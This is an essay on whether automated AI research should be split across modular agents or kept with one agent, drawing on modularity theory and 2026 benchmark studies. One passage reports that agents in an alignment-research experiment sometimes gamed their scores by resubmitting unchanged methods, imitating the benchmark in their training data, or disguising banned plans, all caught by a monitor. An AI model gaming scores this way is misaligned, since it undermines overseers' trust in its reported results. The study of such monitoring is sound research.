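The Christensen Institute gives three conditions for a modular interface: specifiability, verifiability and predictability. A laboratory can apply them to each handover in its research before deciding where to set a fixed interface and where to leave the work with one agent.

### Three conditions for a modular interface

Specifiability means that people on both sides of an interface know which attributes of a part matter to the system. Verifiability means that they can measure those attributes. Predictability means that no unexpected interactions cross the boundary, so a part that meets its specification also works in the finished system. A trailer hitch satisfies all three. The makers of cars and trailers know that the ball's color doesn't matter but its size and strength do, they can measure both, and a standard ball will hold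 any standard socket.

The chain of services in the project on layer caps failed on specifiability because nobody who wrote the specification knew that readings for each layer would matter, although the training software could easily have recorded them. A hypothesis service is more likely to fail on verifiability, because the laboratory wants hypotheses that are true and important but cannot measure truth or importance before it runs the experiments. Predictability fails when a part passes its tests but still disrupts the parts around it. For example, a coding service might change the order in which the training software reads its data, and the analysis service might then attribute to the layer caps an improvement caused by the new order.

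If the specification leaves out an attribute, somebody can add it, provided they notice the omission. If nobody can measure an attribute, the laboratory needs a better test or has to wait for the result. An unexpected interaction between two parts is the hardest failure to fix, because the laboratory may have to develop them together.

### Six handovers

The following table applies the conditions to a project like the one on layer caps. The verdicts are judgments about typical projects, not measurements.

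| Handover | Specifiable? | Verifiable? | Predictable? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question to hypothesis | Partly | No | No | A reader can check that a hypothesis is precise and new, but only the experiment shows whether it was worth testing. |
| Hypothesis to experiment design | Partly | Partly | Partly | A checklist can cover baselines, repeated runs and budget, but not whether the data could settle the question. |
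| Design to code | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Automatic tests catch most departures from the written design, but not from unwritten assumptions. |
| Code to training run | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Logs show whether the run finished within its budget, though some faults appear only at large scale. |
| Results to interpretation | Partly | Partly | No | Anyone can recompute the statistics, but their meaning depends on choices from every earlier stage. |
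| Interpretation to next question | No | No | No | The value of the next question depends on the laboratory's goals and on everything the project turned up. |

Coding and training runs are therefore the best candidates for separate services. Experiment design and interpretation are harder to separate, partly because they depend on each other. A design is good if its results will support a clear interpretation, so whoever chooses the data should also think about what the results could prove. A laboratory might leave the question, hypothesis, design and interpretation with one agent and let it call separate services for code and training runs.

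The verdicts also depend on how much time and compute a test takes. AlphaEvolve didn't need a way to judge proposals in advance, because its evaluation function rejected the bad ones using very little of either. When a trial of layer caps on a small model takes ten minutes, the laboratory can test fifty hypotheses without first judging which are promising. But if the effect appears only in a training run that takes a month, someone has to choose which hypotheses to test.

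### How far research divides

The table is based on the assumption that research has stages with boundaries between them. Richard Ngo doubts that many complex tasks can be divided this way. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a response to Drexler's report, he uses writing the post itself as an example. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and essays, which he kept in mind and often revised as he wrote. He could not see how several services would share the work of understanding a high-level idea, or how one service that understood it would work with another that wrote the essay.

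Ngo accepts that a very capable AI system might consist of modules. He objects to requiring that people specify the modules' roles and interfaces, or even understand them, because people aren't smart enough to know which internal structures work best. Systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output, were already outperforming other approaches in 2019. Ngo also thinks many services would need the same mental abilities, so combining the services would be more efficient. If he is right, the best boundaries in automated research may not match any of the six handovers in the table, which fall between stages that human researchers named for their own use.

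Drexler bases his case on how people already do research. Even one new diagnostic test or treatment usually requires many separate areas of competence, from developing the concept to running experiments and analyzing the data, while other people compare proposals and allocate money. He finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of biomedical research as one task for a generic system to learn. He argues that loosely coupled activities are also enough to advance every part of AI technology, and that a single agent would still have to do the same kinds of work, which putting everything inside one opaque system would only hide.

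This shows that a field can divide its research, but it is weaker evidence that a single project can be divided. Researchers who have never met can build on each other's papers, but within a project the same few people often choose the question, design the experiments and interpret the results. Human researchers may also divide their work because nobody has time to learn every method, a limit that applies much less to a language model. Drexler treats the degree of integration as a matter of convenience, so his disagreement with Ngo is mostly about how large the undivided pieces should be.

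In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson calls an AI service lumpy if it covers a wide set of tasks that would be done much less efficiently if they were split among several services. He compares such services to firms. A firm does better to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when it can't easily write a contract for an outside supplier. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few giant firms, and Hanson thinks that people who expect one huge, unstructured AI system are making a similar mistake. He points out that even the best machine learning systems have a lot of internal structure.

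Comparing each handover to a contract gives a useful test, which is whether both sides can specify and verify the terms. But some of the reasons firms stay small, such as the difficulty of managing thousands of employees, don't apply to software, so we can't use evidence about firm size to determine how large an AI service should be.

Experiments could test the efficiency claims in all three positions. Ngo would have to show that a system free to organize its own work does better research than one with human-defined stages, given the same model and budget, and that the advantage remains after people improve the interfaces. Drexler would have to show that bounded services can match such a system without a coordinator that keeps the whole project in its memory and so amounts to a research agent. To answer Hanson's question, a laboratory could stop an agent at one handover, give a fresh agent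 only the written record, and measure how much worse the finished research is. A small loss would mean the work divides easily at that point.

### Tests of single stages

Several benchmarks test parts of the research process separately. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys them and reports an experiment of its own. CORE-Bench gives agents the code and data from published computational studies and asks them to reproduce the results. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues have found in other work that the best models now do this far better than models could two years ago. RExBench tests the step from design to code. Experts supply the hypotheses and instructions for 12 extensions of published AI papers, agents write the code, and automatic checks run it.

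Earlier and later stages are harder to score. EXP-Bench takes experiments from 51 published AI papers and assesses design, implementation, execution and analysis separately by comparing them with the original procedure, which could penalize a good design that differs from the published one. MLR-Bench, which has 201 topics from research workshops, uses language models to grade individual stages and complete papers. These benchmarks use automatic checks for reproduction and coding, but rely on a reference answer or a model's opinion for much of the rest. This fits the table, though a benchmark shows only how a stage was scored, and better methods may exist.

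Even human experts have trouble verifying finished research. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. This makes acceptance a poor test of automated research, especially when papers cost little to produce. If each paper from a system has a one in ten chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65 percent chance of at least one acceptance to announce. In one case where the number of submissions is known, the AI Scientist-v2 system produced three papers for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

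### Ten problems with measurable results

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested agents on larger pieces of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose problems whose solutions they could measure. An alignment failure is behavior that a model's developers or users don't want, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy). They asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that would reduce ten such failures in small open models.

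For each failure, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score for one benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the new training method closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards balanced improvement and is zero if a method leaves any benchmark unimproved. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 percent on a third would score 40 percent, compared with 57 percent under an ordinary average.

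Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing its own results. A monitor checked the code against the rules, which banned using benchmark data or answers from stronger models. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate program scored it. Each round began in a fresh session, and a memory file carried over what the agent had tried. The agents kept improving. This suggests that a written record can hold much of the information needed for the next attempt, although the researchers did not compare this setup with uninterrupted sessions.

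The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. For all ten failures, the leading method also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. This check is needed because the agents tried roughly 150 methods in a run, and even if all were equally good, random variation would make the best one look about 2.6 standard deviations better than average. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always reduced the unwanted behavior in Petri, an automated audit conducted through conversations with the model.

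For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap across several runs, while human ideas closed an average of 20 percent. But the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human idea. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, so the comparison reflects the benefit of the agents' many scored attempts as well as any difference in skill. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest.

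In 30 runs, the agents started from a human idea, and in 30 others they chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. For these problems, the handover from question to hypothesis hardly mattered, because an agent could discard a poor starting idea after half an hour of training.

The study also shows how much work it takes to make a result checkable. People had to choose the failures and inspect about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every candidate benchmark. When agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. A later monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in some they imitated the benchmark in the training data or disguised a banned plan. None of the 39 attempts became a reported method.

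One interaction still went undetected. Anthropic's summary says the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but scores for following instructions fell in all ten main runs, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods passed because the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it could rule out a collapse but not show that capability was unchanged. In terms of the three conditions, the repaired model met its specification, but the repair probably affected something across the boundary.

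The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result closed 65 percent of the gap on Petri, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is weaker evidence because the agent was optimizing the Petri score, which the main experiments used only as a test.

In another 2026 study from Anthropic, agents outperformed human researchers on the related problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The score was again the strong model's performance.

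### Two questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested what agents could do without such a score. They gave agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents wrote their own papers, which the original authors graded as if reviewing them for a conference.

One question was whether researchers can break a language model's persona into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model for tables of data has become less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and credits for GPU experiments. It could delegate work to other agents and get reviews from several AI tools.

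The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one bug in the harness, and also extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

The original researchers nevertheless rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and soon gave them up. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent studying alarms dismissed six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals could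 not produce a better alarm. Viet Nguyen, who worked on the original paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

AI reviewers had found many of the same weaknesses. The agents' own review process never recommended acceptance, yet the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on alarms with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness. That agent used its whole budget in just over two days but, like the first two, ran experiments that were too small and made no original contribution.

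These failures closely match the table. The agents did well from design to code and from code to training run, but badly at choosing data, interpreting results and deciding what to try next. The first handover is the exception, because the original authors liked the agents' early hypotheses. But an agent that can produce a good hypothesis can't necessarily recognize one, and the agents abandoned theirs after tests too weak to show whether they were right.

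Nguyen could spot the unsupported conclusion because he had spent months on the same question. A laboratory that delegates a new question may have no such reviewer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that many important alignment tasks have no clear measure of success, so automated research might look convincing while containing systematic errors that both people and agents miss. The laboratory could then be confident in an unsafe model, even if no AI system had tried to sabotage the work.

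### Why the results differed

The main experiments in both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a better model can't explain the difference. Checkability is a plausible explanation. Chen and colleagues' agents received a numerical score after every attempt, so they knew which methods to develop further. Kirgis and colleagues' agents received reviews that almost always recommended rejection. Even if a reviewer is right to reject every draft, the rejections give little help in choosing between them. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognized poor work or would have rejected anything.

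But the question about alarms was partly checkable. With data on which a model's accuracy is known to have fallen, anyone can count how often an alarm goes off when it should. The agent made such measurements, and its final method scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It had relied mainly on artificial changes and tested real ones only in its last set of experiments.

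So the agent could measure its results but chose the wrong things to measure, which is a failure of specifiability. Chen and colleagues chose and validated the benchmarks themselves, so their agents did not face this problem. Together, the two studies suggest that agents do well once people have decided what counts as success, which is a narrower claim than that agents succeed when results are checkable.

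Other differences between the studies could also explain the results:

- **The standard.** One group of agents had to beat an untrained model and ideas that people devised in a day. The other had to satisfy the standards of a leading conference, and the reviewers had worked on the question for months.
- **Originality.** A training method could succeed by improving a published technique, and 98 percent of the methods for sycophancy used the same one. A conference paper has to contribute something new.
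- **The number of attempts.** The benchmarks scored about 150 methods in each run, while the conference reviewers graded one paper per question.
- **The harness.** Chen and colleagues built theirs for the task. Kirgis and colleagues used a general-purpose one that crashed and restarted 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other, although the two papers were about equally poor.
- **The judges.** The original authors knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of human control, which they disclose. Chen and colleagues, for their part, include Anthropic researchers testing Anthropic's models.

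Two papers are also a very small sample, and both involved some of the more demanding kinds of AI research. Many laboratory projects, including the one on layer caps, need less originality and have a clearer measure of success.

An experiment could separate some of these explanations by giving the question about alarms to three groups of agents. The first would receive only the question. The second would also receive a varied set of real datasets on which accuracy had fallen. The third would receive everything the second did, plus a score after each attempt, calculated on other datasets it could not see. All three would have the same model, harness and budget, and reviewers would grade the papers without knowing which group wrote them. If the datasets alone made most of the difference, the agents' main weakness would be deciding what to measure. If the agents improved only with scores, they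 would need frequent feedback even after people had decided what to measure.

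## How divided and single-agent systems compare in tests

An experiment can isolate the effect of dividing the work only if it gives one agent and several agents the same model, tools and amount of computing. Researchers have tried this since 2025, mostly with tasks such as financial analysis and software repair rather than AI research.

### Five designs on six benchmarks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the widest comparisons. Its 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of design, model and benchmark, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version in July 2026.

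The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. An independent team has three agents that work without contact, and a final step combines their answers without checking them. A centralized team has an orchestrator that assigns the work and checks the results. A decentralized team has three agents that debate over several rounds. A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also allows some direct contact between the agents. In the main comparison, every agent in a team ran the same model. The models tested ranged from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives average success rates.

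| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
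| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

The centralized team did best on financial analysis, with a relative gain of 80.8 percent. For a question about a merger, one agent could study the regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third the effect on operations. A single agent went through the same sources one after another and did not study any of them in depth.

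In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the item. The centralized team had one agent look up the recipe, another check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third do the crafting. Only the third agent was needed. Independent teams did even worse, with a success rate 70 percent lower than the single agent's.

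This contrast fits Baldwin's distinction between optional parts and necessary steps better than it fits a ranking by difficulty. Kim and colleagues gave the two benchmarks almost the same complexity score, 0.41 for Finance Agent and 0.42 for PlanCraft. But each source in Finance Agent adds information on its own, whereas each move in PlanCraft depends on the one before. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change from using a team was −0.3 percent.

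Kim and colleagues say they matched computing budgets, but their settings allow a single agent 10 iterations and the three workers in a centralized team up to 45 between them. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, and centralized teams took 27.7. Both solved about 46 percent of tasks overall, but the single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so the teams must have used about three times as many tokens. The teams' losses on PlanCraft are therefore more convincing than their gains on Finance Agent, where a single agent with more turns might have closed part of the gap.

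### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid ones and 4.4 for centralized ones. These figures estimate, from records of the runs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many answers were wrong. Independent teams failed 63 percent of tasks and single agents failed 53.4 percent, so the teams failed only about 1.2 times as often. Error amplification had no clear effect on success once the analysis controlled for other team features, such as efficiency.

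In about 16 to 25 percent of cases, single agents failed to use a fact they had already established, compared with 8.3 percent for centralized teams. This supports having a separate reviewer in the project on layer caps. But more channels of communication created more misunderstandings. Coordination failures, such as two agents misreading each other's messages, occurred in 1.8 percent of cases in centralized teams and 12.4 percent in hybrid teams.

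In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of such breakdowns. Kim and colleagues sort them into problems of specification, misalignment between agents, and verification, which roughly match the three conditions for a modular interface.

### A ceiling on the benefit of teams

The finding that matters most for Christensen's theory is a ceiling. According to Kim and colleagues, adding agents brings little or no benefit once a single agent solves more than about 45 percent of the tasks. They derive this level from a regression in which the benefit of more agents depends on how well one agent does alone:

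benefit of more agents ∝ 0.040 − 0.236 × (single agent's success)

Success here is in standard deviations from the average. The benefit reaches zero at 0.17, which corresponds to about 45 percent of tasks.

That level is very uncertain. The first coefficient could plausibly be anywhere from −0.074 to 0.155, which puts the ceiling between 0.31 standard deviations below the average and 0.66 above it, even if we treat the second coefficient as exact. The second coefficient is also uncertain. Its p-value is 0.004 if all 260 results are independent, but they come from only six benchmarks, and allowing for that raises the p-value to 0.105.

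Kim and colleagues nevertheless call the ceiling their most robust finding. But the result that holds up under the stricter test is that teams tend to do better on tasks that single agents also do well. This does not show that adding agents stops helping.

The results on SWE-bench Verified give more direct support. Three models repaired fewer than 45 percent of the problems alone, and each did 10 to 30 percentage points better in its best team. Of the six models above that level, only GPT-5 did better in any team, and only by one problem out of 20. Small samples exaggerate the weaker models' gains, because a model that was unlucky alone will probably do better on another try. Choosing the best of four teams also favors the teams, so the stronger models' lack of improvement is more telling.

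If the ceiling is real, it conflicts with a simple reading of Christensen that treats the single agent as the integrated design and the team as the modular one. On that reading, the single agent should do better while performance falls short, and the team should do better once performance is good enough. Kim and colleagues instead found that teams helped most when performance was poor and lost their advantage as it improved.

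One possible reply is that a success rate of 45 percent is not good enough for most customers, so the tests cover only the first half of Christensen's sequence. He also expected modular products to win on price, speed and fit, which accuracy tests don't measure. But if the teams used three times as many tokens, they were not cheaper.

A better reply is that the analogy is weak. Dividing a task among copies of a model adds extra attempts and checks, which help a weak model more because it makes more mistakes. Christensen compared products whose engineers either designed the parts together or built them to a standard. A team of agents running the same model can benefit from repetition without having better parts.

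Xin Liu, who co-wrote the paper, has also qualified the ceiling. In VentureBeat's *Research shows more agents isn't a reliable path to better enterprise AI*, he advises companies to invest in both designs and recommends teams of agents for tasks that divide naturally, such as financial analysis.

### Equal amounts of thinking

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) controlled the budget more strictly by giving each design the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model generates while working toward an answer. It tested Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 on questions that require several facts in sequence.

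Their argument for a single agent comes from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a team pass to one another. If the team produces M entirely from C, the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than C did:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I stands for the information that one quantity provides about another. An ideal single agent could generate the team's messages itself and then do what the team would have done, so its lowest possible error rate is never higher than the team's.

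Real models are not ideal readers, though, and the inequality does not cover a team that gathers new information. If three agents each search a different set of company filings, their reports may contain facts that a single agent would not have had time to find. The inequality therefore explains a loss on a closed question better than it explains the gain on Finance Agent.

The averages below cover both question sets and all four models. The sequential team splits a question into steps and passes messages along a chain, much like the chain of services. In the debate team, two agents answer separately and then criticize each other's answers.

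| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The result at 100 tokens means little, because no design can reason usefully with so few tokens. From 500 tokens up, the single agent beat the sequential team, usually by about 4 percentage points. It had hardly any advantage over debate at the largest budget. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, debate scored 3 to 5 points higher than the standard single agent on the harder questions at every limit from 500 tokens up. So the evidence against passing work down a chain is stronger than the evidence against using several agents at all.

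Equal token limits also did not guarantee equal use. In a closer analysis with a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced roughly twice as much visible thinking in the sequential team as alone. The team still performed worse than the single agent, which strengthens the main result, but Tran and Kiela warn that they can measure Gemini's thinking only approximately.

That analysis also shows why a laboratory might want both designs. Of 1,175 questions, the single agent and the sequential team both got 265 right, the single agent got another 124, and the team got a different 72. The single agent answered 33 percent correctly and the team 29 percent, but at least one of them was right on 39 percent. A laboratory that could always recognize the correct answer would gain 6 percentage points over the single agent by running both. This is the kind of option value Baldwin and Clark describe,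 although two attempts by the single agent might also differ enough to provide some of it.

The team tended to win by considering more possibilities and to lose by drifting away from the question. The single agent was ahead when Tran and Kiela replaced 30 percent of the tokens in the context with random ones, but the sequential team did better when they replaced 70 percent. The single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences. A long research project can leave an agent with a confused record, but the record would apparently have to be very confused before this kind of division helped.

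### More agents, more messages

Communication can grow faster than the team. Kim and colleagues fitted this curve to the number of turns taken by teams of n agents:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The curve predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, while a single agent averaged 7.2. In Baldwin and Clark's formula, quadrupling the number of modules only doubles option value, so if the number of turns rose this quickly, the extra turns would soon cancel the benefit. But the curve comes from averages over a few designs, and a team that limits which agents talk to each other may do better.

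Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested teams of up to 32 agents on eight small web applications, such as a library system and a birthday reminder. The number of tokens per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents, then rose. Wu and colleagues call this the optimal team size, but total token use kept rising as teams grew. For example, if eight agents each use half as many tokens as a single agent would, together they still use four times as many. The study did not measure whether larger teams built better software.

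They then designed a team in which a coordinator assigns specialized roles and restricts direct contact between agents. On five web applications, the team completed 85.7 percent of the required functions, compared with 82.0 percent for Claude Code, the coding agent used as the single-agent baseline. Both used about 7,400 tokens. This is a rare case of a team doing slightly better with nearly equal token use, but two of the five applications account for most of the gain. The team was also slower, averaging 214.5 seconds compared with 159.7 for Claude Code, mainly because of one slow application.

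The same team completed 84 percent of functions, compared with 51 percent for MetaGPT, an older system of specialized agents. The team also used four times as many tokens, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the new structure alone.

Teams might still be worthwhile if they finish sooner. Amdahl's law gives the greatest possible speedup when a fraction f of the work can be divided among p workers:

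speedup = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/p]

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task in which 80 percent of the work can be divided among workers. Four workers can finish it at most 2.5 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can make it more than five times as fast. If a laboratory's agents spend half their time waiting for one training run, adding agents can at most double the speed. These figures also leave out the time agents spend coordinating, which is probably why the team that Wu and colleagues built was slower despite its extra workers.

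### Companies and cooperation

Companies that build agents have drawn different lessons from their own work. *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) describes Anthropic's team of agents for searching and summarizing information. Kim and colleagues cite it for a fifteenfold increase in token use but do not give the baseline. Tran and Kiela cite it for the point that much of teams' apparent advantage comes from the additional computing.

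Cognition, which makes coding agents, argued in its 2025 article *Don't Build Multi-Agents* for keeping the work in a single thread of context. The two positions need not conflict, because searching for information often divides into separate questions, as in Finance Agent, while one change to a program can affect every later change. The chain of services in the project on layer caps lost context in the way Cognition warns about.

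Later evidence on coding agents supports Cognition's caution. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes tests in which two models working together did worse than one working alone.

Some of these failures may come from how models behave rather than from the division itself. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight language models that were told to maximize their group's revenue in a setting where they lost nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 percent of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small incentives to share helped those models, and explicit protocols roughly doubled the results of models that had failed for lack of skill. Developers may therefore be able to reduce the losses from dividing work through better training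 and design rules.

### Do the results hold for newer models?

Kim and colleagues checked their findings on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but only on BrowseComp-Plus. The single agents solved 45, 36 and 34 percent of the tasks, and the best teams solved 48, 50 and 48 percent. This fits the idea that a stronger single agent leaves less room for improvement. But the regression predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three models, and it was not the best for any of them. On the original models, the regression had correctly predicted the best design for 87 percent of held-out configurations.

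Tran and Kiela also tested several versions of Gemini without a limit on thinking. Better models improved both designs, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead of the sequential team. This suggests the result does not depend on one version, although these tests did not hold computing equal between the two designs.

Tests with the models of late 2026 are harder to interpret. *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) compares a single agent with a team, using GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the two designs chose base-year plans of identical cost for five of eight electricity systems, and the team's plans cost slightly more for New York, Mexico and South Africa. Dividing the work brought no advantage there, but a planning problem with a well-defined cost may lead both designs to the same answer. The costs are those of the electricity systems, not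 of computing, so the result does not show which design used the model more efficiently.

Neither the 45 percent ceiling nor the gains on financial analysis has yet been clearly tested on late-2026 models with equal computing for divided and single-agent systems. Models have improved so much that single agents may now score above 45 percent on many tasks where they scored below it in 2025, so a laboratory should measure its own single agent before relying on the older gains.

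### Assembled systems that newer models passed

On each of two well-known benchmarks, a system built around existing models took the lead, but a newer model soon passed it. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few colored grids, Johan Land's system led until Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think overtook it. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Google's AI co-mathematician led until GPT-6 Astra passed it.

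Each comparison between record holders changes both the model and the design, so it doesn't show that better models make assembled systems unnecessary. The available results cover only the older model in the assembled system and the newer model alone. To separate the effects of model and design, we would also need results for the older model alone and the newer model in the same assembled system. If the newer model would have gained just as much from that system, the design was still useful and only its model was out of date.

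*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares three successive releases each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, using the same harness, prompts and computing budget. A test of whether the gain from assembly shrinks as models improve would need these controls, with both an assembled system and a single agent run on each release in such a series.

The two FrontierMath results are also hard to compare because the set of problems changed between them. A higher score on the corrected set may partly reflect the corrections, so it is safer to compare the systems only on problems that appear in both versions.

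A product that looks like one model may also run several attempts inside. Suppose each attempt at a puzzle succeeds 40 percent of the time, attempts are independent, and the product can recognize a correct answer. A single attempt scores 40 percent, but four attempts together score 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 percent. The customer would still see one model and one answer. The harness that a provider builds around its own model can also raise scores without the customer seeing it. These cases show that a purchased product can replace an assembled one, but they don't show whether the purchased product is a single system inside.

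### Tests on AI research

Terminal-Bench includes some tasks that involve training models, but Kim and colleagues used only 20 of its tasks, which also covered subjects such as security and system administration. Two newer benchmarks are much closer to the work of AI labs. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), agents design algorithms for AI, and in *Singularity-Bench* (2026), they train models and improve the software that runs them. However, the published results for both compare different models and settings, not a single agent with a team running the same model.

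The studies by Chen and colleagues and by Kirgis and colleagues also leave this question open, because both mainly compared the agents' results with human research. The evidence on whether AI research should be divided among agents is therefore mostly indirect.

The newer benchmarks show why a fair test would be difficult. In one task from *Singularity-Bench*, agents train a small language model within a fixed time. The five best submissions also got the most computing out of the hardware, between 1.1 and 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations. No other valid submission exceeded 6.7 × 10¹⁹. A team might win such a test because one agent kept the chips busy while another planned the next run. That would be a benefit of dividing the work, but it would not show that the team had better ideas.

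Equal spending on the agents would not be enough for a fair comparison either. On *AI4AI-Bench*, Claude Opus 5 had the best overall result at a median cost of $181, less than half that of the second-placed system. A comparison should therefore record separately what the agents spend on thinking, what they spend on experiments, and how long the project takes.

### Copies and specialists

Most of these tests divide a task among copies of one model. They can show whether separate contexts, extra attempts or a reviewer improve that model's results on a given task. But the copies have the same knowledge even when they are given different roles, such as chemist, statistician and reviewer. The tests therefore provide much less evidence about Drexler's proposal, in which services have different training, tools and methods.

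Giving copies of a model specialized jobs does not seem to be enough to make them outperform a single agent. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* compares one model that sees all the data from a simulated Mars rover with a team of separate agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning. The single agent was faster and used fewer tokens. Its decisions were also somewhat more accurate, but that difference could be due to chance.

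Mixing different models has produced uneven results so far. Kim and colleagues found that centralized teams combining stronger and weaker models scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralized mixtures scored 2 points higher. Most of these mixtures combined models of different strength from the same company, so they do not test specialists that each do one job better than any general model. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* that combining different models will be essential, but acknowledge that current methods have limitations.

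The tests also measure each system at one moment, whereas in Baldwin and Clark's theory much of the value of a modular design comes from later upgrades. A team that scores slightly lower than a single agent today could still be the better investment if its owner can improve one service every week. To measure that advantage, researchers would have to upgrade both systems repeatedly on the same budget and compare how quickly they improve.

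## What the theories predict for laboratories and their suppliers

The laboratory could rent a better service from another company, or download a model that a competitor trained, instead of building every upgrade itself. Both theories make claims about firms as well as designs, so before applying them to AI laboratories we need to know how closely the structure of firms matches the structure of designs.

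### Why firms resemble their products

Baldwin and Clark assumed that boundaries between firms would follow boundaries between modules. They were relying on an idea that Clark had published with Rebecca Henderson in 1990, now known as the mirroring hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, organizations come to resemble the designs they make because people communicate mostly with those whose work affects their own.

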